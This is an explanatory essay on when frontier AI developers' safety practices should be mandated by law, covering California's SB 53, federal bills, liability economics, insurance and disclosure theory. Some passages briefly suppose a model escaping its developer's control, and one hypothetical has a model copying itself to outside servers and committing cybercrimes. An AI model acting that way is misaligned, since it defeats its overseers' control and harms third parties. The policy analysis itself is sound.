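# When Should Frontier AI Developers' Safety Practices Be Required by Law?

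## Mandatory, voluntary and the steps between

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, answer expert questions in biology and chemistry, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. The same abilities could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and a model acting on its own could do damage nobody intended. The developers have therefore adopted safety practices, at first voluntarily. Since January 2026 a California law has made several of these practices legal duties for the largest firms, and legislators elsewhere have enacted or proposed more. The dispute is over which practices should be mandatory, meaning that the law requires them and penalizes failure to carry them out, and which should be left to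 the developers' judgment.

### The practices

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help cause severe harm. Evaluators might ask the model for help with the hard steps in making a pathogen, or have it try to break into a simulated company network. A safety framework is a published document in which the developer explains how it assesses severe risks, which test results it considers alarming, and which safeguards must then be in place. Developers usually report the test results in a system card, a document published with the model that also describes its abilities and limits.

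An incident report is a notice to an authority that something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model or a model escaping its developer's control. In an independent audit, a body with no stake in the result examines a developer's models or conduct. The auditor may check only whether the developer followed its own framework, or may judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which is much harder.

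Developers also protect their model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. Finally, a whistleblower channel lets employees report dangers or broken rules and protects them from retaliation.

### From private habit to permission

"Mandatory" and "voluntary" are the ends of a scale, and most of the practical argument is about the middle. A developer that tests a model intended for its own staff, and tells nobody, is following a private habit that it can stop at any time without anyone outside noticing.

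A public promise is harder to drop. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, which sets out how it manages extreme risks, and it still describes the policy as voluntary. Such a promise may carry some legal weight in the United States. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, has long brought cases against companies that broke their published privacy policies. It is less clear whether the same legal theory applies to safety frameworks. The agency would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their choices, and a firm that buys a coding assistant may never have looked at the developer's policy on bioweapons. A framework is even harder to enforce if it mostly states intentions and reserves the right to revise them.

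A government that buys AI can write a safety practice into the contract. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain documents such as model or system cards from vendors of large language models. The aim was political neutrality in the models' answers, but a similar clause could require dangerous-capability tests. Developers can forgo the sale, so the clause's influence depends on how much they want the government as a customer.

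The next step is a legal duty to write a plan and follow it. The leading example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of weights and the risks of models in internal use. The state does not choose the thresholds. This is management-based regulation, which requires a firm to write and follow its own risk plan instead of prescribing the measures. The requirement on outside evaluators shows the weakness of this approach. The framework must describe how the developer approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and a company that wrote that it seldom uses them would seem to satisfy the wording. The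 company must still follow what it wrote, and the statute also forbids materially false statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Under a duty to disclose, the law begins to specify what developers must publish. SB 53 also requires a transparency report at or before the release of each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer may lawfully report that they were not involved at all, though publishing this would be awkward. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full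 text for five years.

A prescribed standard removes more of the developer's discretion. A simple example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress that would lead to rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill, would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Its standard for the very largest developers is mitigation "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Although this is formally a standard, two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a given model meets it.

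The strictest requirement is that a developer get the state's approval before releasing a model. Drug companies and aircraft makers work under this rule, but no US law applies it to AI models. China has come closer. Since 2023, it has required providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms, mainly because of concern about the content of the answers.

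A practice can fall on several of these steps at once. Anthropic now keeps both a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, and its older voluntary policy, which can go beyond the law or differ from it. In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit is nonetheless relevant, though not conclusive, if someone later sues over harm from the model. A cautious company lawyer may therefore treat an audit as close to mandatory.

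How binding a practice is also depends on whom the law covers. SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold but adds tests based mainly on spending. The spending threshold is $1 billion on AI development over 36 months for a "large" developer and $10 billion for a "very large" one, and the revenue tests are $50 million and $5 billion. Under either scheme, a company below the lowest threshold has no duties, however dangerous its model turns out to be. The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53, where it wrote that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

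### Why market failure is the usual test

Economists ordinarily look for a market failure before they recommend a mandate, meaning a situation in which voluntary dealings leave society worse off than a feasible alternative would. The idea draws on the first theorem of welfare economics. If markets are competitive, buyers and sellers know what they are trading, and no effects fall on outsiders, then trade ends at a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Under those conditions, a mandatory safety practice is either something firms would have done anyway or something that costs more than it is worth. Real markets fail to meet the conditions in various ways, and each failure is a possible reason to intervene.

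Suppose a test costs a developer $2 million and lowers the expected damage from a model by $10 million. A developer that would bear all of the damage runs the test voluntarily. A developer that would bear only a tenth of it skips the test, because testing would lower its own expected losses by only $1 million. Society then forgoes a net gain of $8 million that a mandate would have secured. If the test instead lowers expected damage by only $1.5 million, the market failure remains, because the developer still ignores nine-tenths of the damage, but a mandate would waste $500,000. A market failure therefore makes a mandate worth considering, but whether to adopt one depends on what the practice would achieve and cost under a real regulator with limited staff and knowledge. This is why the definition refers to a feasible alternative rather than an ideal one.

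US federal agencies work under a version of this test. Executive Order 12866, issued by President Clinton in 1993, requires them to identify the problem they mean to address, including any market failure, before they regulate. The test also helps in choosing a remedy. Publishing test results may be enough if customers would pay for safety but cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, but it may change very little if the people at risk buy nothing from the developer.

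California's legislature reasoned this way only in part. In its findings for SB 53, it acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but concluded that the public needs mandatory, standardised reporting because not all developers report consistently and sufficiently. It did not explain why that shortfall would persist. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued that the law keeps companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic already did much of what the law requires and so had less to lose from it than a rival that did not.

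### The argument from severity

Many advocates of regulation believe that a severe enough risk justifies a legal duty by itself, so the state does not first have to show why voluntary practice falls short. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, to Russian roulette. The article also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four.

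The argument behind the alarm is serious because societies usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, and nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone or compensate the people killed by a smaller one. People may also have a claim not to face a risk of death that they never accepted, whatever an efficiency calculation shows. The precautionary principle in environmental law is similar. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

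The severity of a risk does not determine which practice the law should require. Senator Bernie Sanders cites catastrophic risk to justify a ban on superintelligence, while the California Legislature cited it to justify a publication duty. Choosing between them requires asking the economist's questions about how much each measure lowers the risk and what burden it imposes. Sceptics also dispute the probabilities, and a chief executive's one-in-four estimate is a personal judgment rather than a measurement.

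The two approaches overlap in practice, because a disaster that kills thousands of strangers is both severe and a very clear market failure. This is true even if the disaster would also kill the developer's executives, who have reason to weigh their own lives against their profits but no commercial reason to weigh everyone else's. The approaches differ over the burden of proof. Someone who starts from market failure expects the state to show that voluntary practice is inadequate, while someone who starts from severity expects the developer to show that its model is safe and would hold the model back until it does. SB 53 draws on both. It selects the risks it covers by severity, chiefly single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it justifies the duty with the finding about inconsistent reporting.

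### The law in December 2026

According to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie, the federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, while several states have adopted binding ones. California, New York and Illinois have the most substantial state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo an outside audit. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. No federal statute yet requires frontier developers in general to follow any of the practices. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to committee the day it was introduced. Neither it nor the other proposals in Congress have become law.

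| Instrument | Status | Practices made binding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025; the Act set August 2026 as the start of fines | Technical documentation for most models; for the most capable, also risk evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity | The Act |
| EU code of practice for those models | Published July 2025; voluntary | None by itself; signatories use it to show compliance with the Act | The code |
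| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | AGORA; Tam |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | Safety framework and incident reports, broadly as in California | Tam; DLA Piper |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Duties similar to California's, plus an annual independent audit | Tam; DLA Piper |
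| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 9, 2026; auditors must register by 2029 | Registration and independence rules for auditors; no duty to commission an audit | Mondaq |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026; in committee, under revision | None yet; would require frameworks, transparency and incident reports, and audits | LegiScan; Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced July 23, 2026; in committee | None yet; would require a shutdown capability and incident reports | Broadband Breakfast |
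| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026 | None yet; would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Crowell & Moring |
| Executive order on AI security, June 2026 | In effect | None for developers; federal review of new models is voluntary | Tam |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Signed; voluntary | None | AP |

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors but do not require developers to use one, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could mislead readers. Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to study stronger measures, including auditors stationed inside frontier companies and wider incident reporting. President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White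 House Accord. It mentions internal and external auditors, but it ranks as a public promise on the scale above.

Congress has not settled how a federal law would affect state laws. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more, or a floor, which allows them to. The FRONTIER Act began in June 2026 as a draft called the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft combined transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification with a three-year preemption clause. Critics objected at once. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that preemption would be a "generational mistake". The July bill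 narrowed the clause to the subjects the bill itself regulates. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting, but they would keep their authority over matters such as child safety. The official summary of the July bill has no section on whistleblowers, though a separate bill on the subject has been in committee since May 2025.

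On November 19 Trahan released a new outline that would make the federal law a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, and that the full text was still unpublished ten days after the outline's release. If Congress passed a lighter audit rule than Illinois has, the Illinois rule would still apply. Someone, presumably a court, would also have to decide which of the two differently designed rules is more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

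She is freer to do so partly because of the midterm elections of November 3. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and the new Congress convenes in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act and its rivals will have to be reintroduced. Representative Ted Lieu, who wants his kill-switch bill passed before the session ends, is also drafting a testing and audit bill with its own floor. In the Senate, Mark Warner proposes model testing under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, while Sanders and his allies want to halt advanced development first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing as uncertain under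 divided government. That caution seems right, because Trump remains president and has resisted measures that he thinks would hinder the industry, and Senate Democrats are four votes short of the number needed to end a filibuster.

States are going ahead with their own AI laws despite the administration's attempts to override them. Those attempts began with an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts over the past year was a statute. Unless a court or Congress intervenes, New York's duties will begin in January, in addition to California's.

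## Harm to outsiders and the limits of liability

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction. Factory smoke is the textbook case, because the neighbours breathe it whether or not they buy anything from the factory. A severe AI accident could be an externality on a far larger scale. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, most of the people who fell ill would never have dealt with the developer, and they would have had no say in how carefully it tested the model. The argument for a mandate that starts here has three steps:

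1. A severe accident would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the developer.
2. The developer therefore gains less from preventing the accident than society does.
3. A firm that gains less from care than society does will take too little of it, unless something makes it pay for the harm.

The argument fits some accidents better than others. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) separates accidents that hurt a developer's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. If a coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a large company's systems, the victim is a customer who can negotiate for compensation in the contract or move to a rival, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent such bugs. Trout's example of harm to third parties is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone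 shuts it down. Its victims have no contract with the developer. The two categories overlap in practice, since an outage at a bank also hurts its depositors, but the case for intervention is clearest for the runaway model and the pathogen.

Millions of strangers who do not know they are at risk cannot organise a deal to pay the developer to be more careful, even though such a deal is possible in theory.

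Developers also don't capture all the benefits of their models, for example when research that used a model leads to a cheaper drug. These benefits to outsiders are externalities too, and they count against a precaution that delays a useful release. But they don't justify skipping a test that delays nothing and costs less than the harm it prevents.

### Making the developer pay

The law already has a way of making firms pay for harm, because the people harmed can sue. If the prospect of a lawsuit gives developers enough reason to be careful, a mandate adds cost with little benefit.

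Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains the two basic rules in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore weighs the cost of each precaution against the full expected harm, as society would want. Under the negligence rule, which is more common, a firm pays only if it took less care than a court considers due. If the court sets due care at the right level, the firm takes that much care because doing so is cheaper than paying damages. Neither rule requires a regulator to decide in advance which tests a developer should run.

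Negligence law is better at making a firm careful about each risk than at limiting how many risks it takes, because courts ask how carefully the firm acted and seldom whether it should have acted so often. Shavell mentions that research and development is hard to fit into the negligence standard. A developer could meet the standard for every model and still train too many risky ones. Trout adds that in practice courts tend to compare a firm with the best practices of its industry. If no developer runs a particular test, a victim will struggle to show that leaving it out was negligent.

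### When regulation does better than liability

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984), the standard comparison of the two approaches, identifies four factors that determine whether society should prefer liability or regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and how much each system costs to run.

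Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which is an advantage if the firm knows more than a regulator would. Developers know far more about their own models than any agency does, which counts against detailed technical rules. But a government may have intelligence that developers lack about groups trying to build a weapon, and neither side has good information about how likely a catastrophe is.

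A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause. Bankruptcy caps its losses, so it has no financial reason to prevent the part of the damage that exceeds what it owns. Nuclear accidents and asbestos are familiar examples of such damage in other industries. Whether a frontier developer is judgment-proof depends on its finances and the size of the accident.

The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit may be the more serious problem for AI. Someone who makes a pathogen with a model's help may also have used other models and the scientific literature, and investigators may never learn which source mattered. The developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm, and a court might agree. If the developer has released the model's weights, the attacker can run the model on a private machine, leaving the developer no record. An intrusion by a model running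 on the developer's own servers should be easier to trace, provided the developer keeps the logs.

Administrative cost usually favours liability, because court cases arise only after harm occurs, while taxpayers fund a regulator every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell reports estimates suggesting that the liability system spends a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. For frontier AI, this determinant probably matters less than the other three, because there are only a few developers to supervise and a system that acts after the harm has little appeal when the harm could be a pandemic.

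Shavell thought society was broadly right to leave everyday accidents to the courts and to regulate major hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI resembles those hazards in that the harm could be large and difficult to trace. But unlike with many of them, regulators still know little about which precautions work, so requiring precautions is harder than requiring milk to be pasteurised was.

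### A precaution that nobody buys

A companion paper by Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the weaknesses of liability into a formula. Suppose a firm spends *x* on care and then has a probability *p(x)* of causing an accident with harm *h*. Society wants the firm to choose the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

But the firm owns assets of only *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*. It therefore minimises

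*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × (*h* or *y*, whichever is smaller)

If *q* is below one or *y* is below *h*, the firm spends too little.

A hypothetical precaution costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents $100 million a year in expected harm to society, twice what it costs. The table shows what the same precaution is worth to four firms, where *q* is the chance that a court holds the firm liable.

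| Firm | Expected payment if the accident happens | Yearly value of the precaution to the firm | Does it pay $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full and is certain to be liable | $100 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| Can pay only $20 billion and is certain to be liable | $20 billion | $20 million | No |
| Can pay in full, with a 40% chance of being liable | $40 billion | $40 million | No |
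| Can pay only $20 billion, with a 40% chance of being liable | $8 billion | $8 million | No |

A firm buys the precaution only if it expects to pay, on average, at least $50 billion after an accident. If it has only $50 billion to lose, it buys the precaution only when it is certain to be held liable. If it can pay $80 billion, a 62.5% chance of being held liable is enough, and if it can pay the full damages, a 50% chance is enough.

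Courts could correct for the 40% chance of liability by awarding more than the harm. Shavell gives a formula that divides the harm by the chance of liability, which here raises damages from $100 billion to $250 billion. The firm's expected payment would then equal the harm, but only if the firm had $250 billion. A firm with $100 billion would pay no more than before. Larger awards are therefore a poor remedy for catastrophes that a developer could barely pay for even without the increase.

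To get around this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested awarding punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it is still solvent. This works only if a smaller accident comes first, and US courts normally reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct.

### Using both

Shavell used the model to compare liability alone, regulation alone and the two together. The regulator in the model cannot tell how much harm each firm might cause, so it sets one minimum level of care for all of them. That minimum is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. If firms are also liable for harm, the more dangerous ones take more care than the minimum to protect themselves from liability. The regulator can then lower the minimum and spare the safer firms some needless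 expense, so using both is generally best.

In the paper's numerical example, firms might cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best minimum is $86.12 of spending on care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of being sued, the best minimum falls to $70, and it affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the rest already spend more. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of being sued, the best minimum is $76. With $60,000 and 50%, it returns to $86.12, because liability is too weak to make any firm spend more than the minimum.

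Combining regulation with liability has no advantage in two cases. One is the case just described, where regulation alone does just as well. The other is when firms can always pay damages and victims always sue, which makes liability alone enough.

A light rule such as California's SB 53, which lets developers write their own safety plans, makes sense if the threat of lawsuits leads them to do more than the rule requires. It is harder to defend for harms so large or so difficult to trace that the threat is weak. The model also counts against giving developers immunity from suit in return for compliance, since that would remove their incentive to exceed the minimum. California's SB 813 avoids this by treating a developer's audit as evidence in a lawsuit without deciding the case.

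The model assumes that the regulator does not know each firm's potential harm but does know how much a given amount of care lowers the chance of an accident. The second assumption is generous to regulators, because nobody knows this for frontier AI. In an extension of the model, Shavell lets the regulator know something about the risk that firms do not. The case for regulation is then stronger if firms underestimate the danger, while liability alone can be enough if they overestimate it. The AI dispute is partly about whether firms underestimate or overestimate the danger, and economics cannot settle that question.

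### How large a harm could developers pay for?

Trout tested the judgment-proof premise in 2025 by asking whether each developer could withstand a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have withstood it, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly have gone bankrupt. OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, and Anthropic, at about $60 billion, probably did not have $20 billion available, so their survival would have depended largely on whether investors provided more money after a disaster.

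The sums have changed a great deal since then. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Trout put at about $2 billion, had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source who spoke to Reuters. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A $20 billion judgment would equal less than 2% of that valuation. The table's assumption that a firm can pay only $20 billion is therefore reasonable for a smaller developer but no longer for OpenAI.

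However, a developer's valuation reflects the profits that investors expect, and a catastrophe could destroy those expectations just as the victims file suit. The victims might then recover far less than the valuation suggests. The valuation still affects how the developer behaves beforehand, because the owners stand to lose all of it.

Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the size of the harm. For the largest developers, it fails at $1 billion, the damage threshold in SB 53, and at $20 billion. At $100 billion, the richest technology companies could probably pay, but OpenAI and Anthropic might need money from investors or lenders. At $1 trillion, the premise holds for practically every developer, since the sum exceeds the net assets that Trout reports for even the richest. An accident could cause that much harm without threatening civilisation. US agencies generally value the prevention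 of one death at more than $10 million, so 100,000 deaths would count as over $1 trillion of harm, although courts often award families less.

Smaller developers would be unable to pay full damages at much lower levels of harm, yet SB 53 places lighter duties on them or none. This lighter treatment is reasonable as long as only the richest companies can build the most dangerous models, but it becomes less reasonable as the cost of building a model with a given capability falls. Company structure can also weaken liability. A parent company is not ordinarily liable for its subsidiary's debts, so a developer with a very rich owner may have much less at stake than the owner's wealth suggests.

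### What insurers could correct

If a developer cannot pay for the harm it might cause, the law could require it to carry insurance. The insurer would charge in advance for the expected harm, and would have a reason to inspect the developer and lower its premium if the developer took more care. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that find the judgment-proof effect, and Judson Boomhower's study of drilling, which found an improvement when insurance became compulsory. But a firm that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to avoid them, which economists call moral hazard, and insurers do not always watch closely enough to make up for it.

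Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI. The company did not fund the research, but it could gain from wider use of AI insurance.

He found little evidence that judgment-proofness is the main problem for the major developers, a conclusion that surprised him and conflicts with his earlier work. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. But his test shows only that $20 billion of insurance would add little to what these companies already have at stake, not that they could pay for a catastrophe costing fifty times as much.

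Trout sees larger distortions elsewhere, mainly in rare and severe accidents that hurt third parties. Besides the race for market share, he points to safety research, which costs a lot at the start and which rivals can copy once it works. AI developers also share a reputation, so a careless one could harm its rivals, much as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned the public and regulators against the whole US nuclear industry. Startup founders also tend to be overconfident, and the one who builds the most powerful system fastest may well be the one who most underestimates the danger. The evidence for these points comes mostly from economic theory and other industries, because AI has had no comparable accident. But they matter for the choice of remedy, because even a developer that could pay for all the harm would take too little care if it believed the accident could not happen.

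He is much less concerned about small, frequent accidents and those that hurt customers. There is little case for a mandate here, because a developer gains business by stopping its chatbot from inventing facts, and insurers already offer policies for this kind of failure.

Nuclear power is Trout's best example of what insurers can do about severe accidents. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and sets premiums partly by what the inspections find. After Three Mile Island, the plant operators set up a body to inspect one another and a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. An operator must join the inspection body to buy the mutual's policy, and the body's reports also affect the premium. An AI equivalent could pay for safety research and share the results with its members. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because American Nuclear Insurers already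 covered the industry when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Federal regulators could also revoke a plant's licence throughout.

Insurers cannot cover human extinction, and they do not cover a policyholder's intentional attacks. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers have also handled unforeseen dangers badly, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under a negligence rule, an insurer can reduce its losses by helping the policyholder avoid blame, which does nothing for the victims. For this reason, Trout thinks insurance would work better alongside strict liability.

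The $20 billion limit also matters. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, which can pay only $20 billion itself, must also carry $20 billion of insurance. The firm and its insurer could then lose $40 billion between them in the accident, so the precaution is worth $40 million to them. They still skip it because it costs $50 million.

Compulsory insurance is still a mandate, because the state would have to force developers to take part. A judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure against losses it would never pay, and an overconfident one thinks the premium is a waste. Trout therefore recommends a legal requirement, limited to catastrophic risks and designed to create one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own. He also wants the law to stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it wholly controls. The plan would leave the choice of precautions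 largely to the insurer, which could adjust them faster than a legislature could, but he does not compare it in depth with licensing or direct supervision.

### What US agencies must show before they regulate

A federal agency that wanted to require safety tests would have to address many of these points in writing. The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) Circular A-4 explains how to carry out the analysis that Executive Order 12866 requires. The 2003 version is in force. The Biden administration replaced it with OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), but in January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw the new version and reinstate the old one.

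Under the 2003 circular, an agency should say whether its rule addresses a significant market failure or some other compelling public need. The circular lists externalities, market power, and inadequate or asymmetric information among the main types of market failure. The agency should describe the failure and, where feasible, quantify it. Even if the failure is clear, the agency should first consider alternatives to federal regulation, which the circular says include product liability lawsuits. To justify a rule on frontier AI, an agency should therefore show that a pathogen would harm strangers and also explain why the threat of lawsuits falls short, which means estimating what developers could pay and how often they would escape liability.

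The 2003 text rests on standard benefit-cost analysis, which the economist Kenkel describes as a tool for evaluating whether regulations fix market failures. The 2023 revision was more controversial. Susan Dudley (2023), in *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility*, objected that the draft was too expansive to restrain agencies in any principled way, and that it let them override people's choices on the ground that people are biased. She also noted that the executive order covers the failures of public institutions as well as private markets, so an agency should ask whether government helped cause the problem.

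None of this binds Congress or the states. California could pass SB 53 without any such analysis, and Congress could order an agency to write rules for frontier developers even if no one had demonstrated a market failure. National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026) reports that an April 2026 rule requires the Transportation Department to tailor its regulations narrowly to identified market failures or statutory mandates, so an instruction from Congress can replace the economic showing. The department must normally still publish a cost-benefit analysis and explain why a rule is warranted if its costs exceed its benefits.

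## What developers know and others do not

Circular A-4 also lists asymmetric information as a market failure. It occurs when one party knows something relevant to a decision that the other does not know and cannot easily check. A hospital choosing an AI model can test its medical answers in an afternoon, but it cannot easily find out whether the same model would help someone make a nerve agent. The developer may have spent weeks studying that question.

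Test results are the easiest kind of hidden knowledge to share, because a developer that has run a dangerous-capability test already knows the score and only has to publish it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, observes that companies already produce much of what a disclosure law would cover. It cites the energy industry as a warning, because energy companies did not fully share what they knew about climate change with policymakers or the public.

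A company can announce that it screens questions about pathogens or keeps its model weights on isolated machines, but outsiders cannot watch it do so. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the secrecy of AI development makes it difficult or impossible to assess whether self-reported safety claims are true. Publishing such a claim helps only if someone can check it, such as an auditor who inspects the logs or an employee who can safely report that the claim is false.

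In other cases nobody knows. Until someone tests a new model, even its developer can only guess whether it could break into a power company's network. The developer and the public both lack that knowledge, and a duty to publish results would not supply it. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the work of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks developers' safety policies. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, meaning a model's ability to pursue a task for a long time without supervision. OpenAI would need to invent a better test. Bommasani and colleagues conclude more generally that developers can disclose only what they know and cannot fully understand their models' risks by themselves.

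Hiding a result is sometimes hard to distinguish from not having one. A developer that chooses not to run a cheap test has no result to hide, but its customers would still like to know that it did not run the test. A duty to publish bad results may also make developers less willing to run tests that could produce them.

### Why hidden quality is a problem

George Akerlof used the example of used cars in 1970 to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 to buyers and half are worth $4,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer about $7,000, the average. An owner who values a good car at $8,000 will keep it. Only the bad cars remain on sale, so the price falls to $4,000. The good cars go unsold, even though buyers who could identify them would pay more than their owners want.

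Sellers can often choose how good their product is, which makes matters worse. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* applies this to restaurants. Diners who cannot see the kitchen will not pay extra for a clean one, so the owner has little reason to clean it beyond the legal minimum. An AI developer has a similarly weak incentive to spend $50 million on better safeguards if its customers cannot tell them from a rival's empty promises.

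### Why firms might disclose anyway

A firm with a good product can prove to buyers that it is good. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out what happens when firms can do this. As *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) summarises the argument, the best firms disclose so that they can charge more, the next best then disclose to avoid being mistaken for worse firms, and so on. Economists call this process unraveling. By the end, buyers treat silence as a sign of poor quality, so all but the worst firms disclose without any law requiring it.

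In a hypothetical market, 100 developers are spread evenly over five levels of safety, where 5 is the safest. Each knows its own level and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Buyers pay according to the level they expect, and they expect a silent developer to be as safe as the average silent developer.

| Levels still silent | Average level of the silent developers | Who gains by speaking |
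|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | Level 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Level 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end, only the 20 developers at level 1 stay silent, and buyers can infer their level from that silence. Buyers therefore know every developer's level, so a mandate would add paperwork but no information. Hotz and Xiao point out that the government could then help buyers only by making it cheap to prove a claim, for example by running a public testing laboratory.

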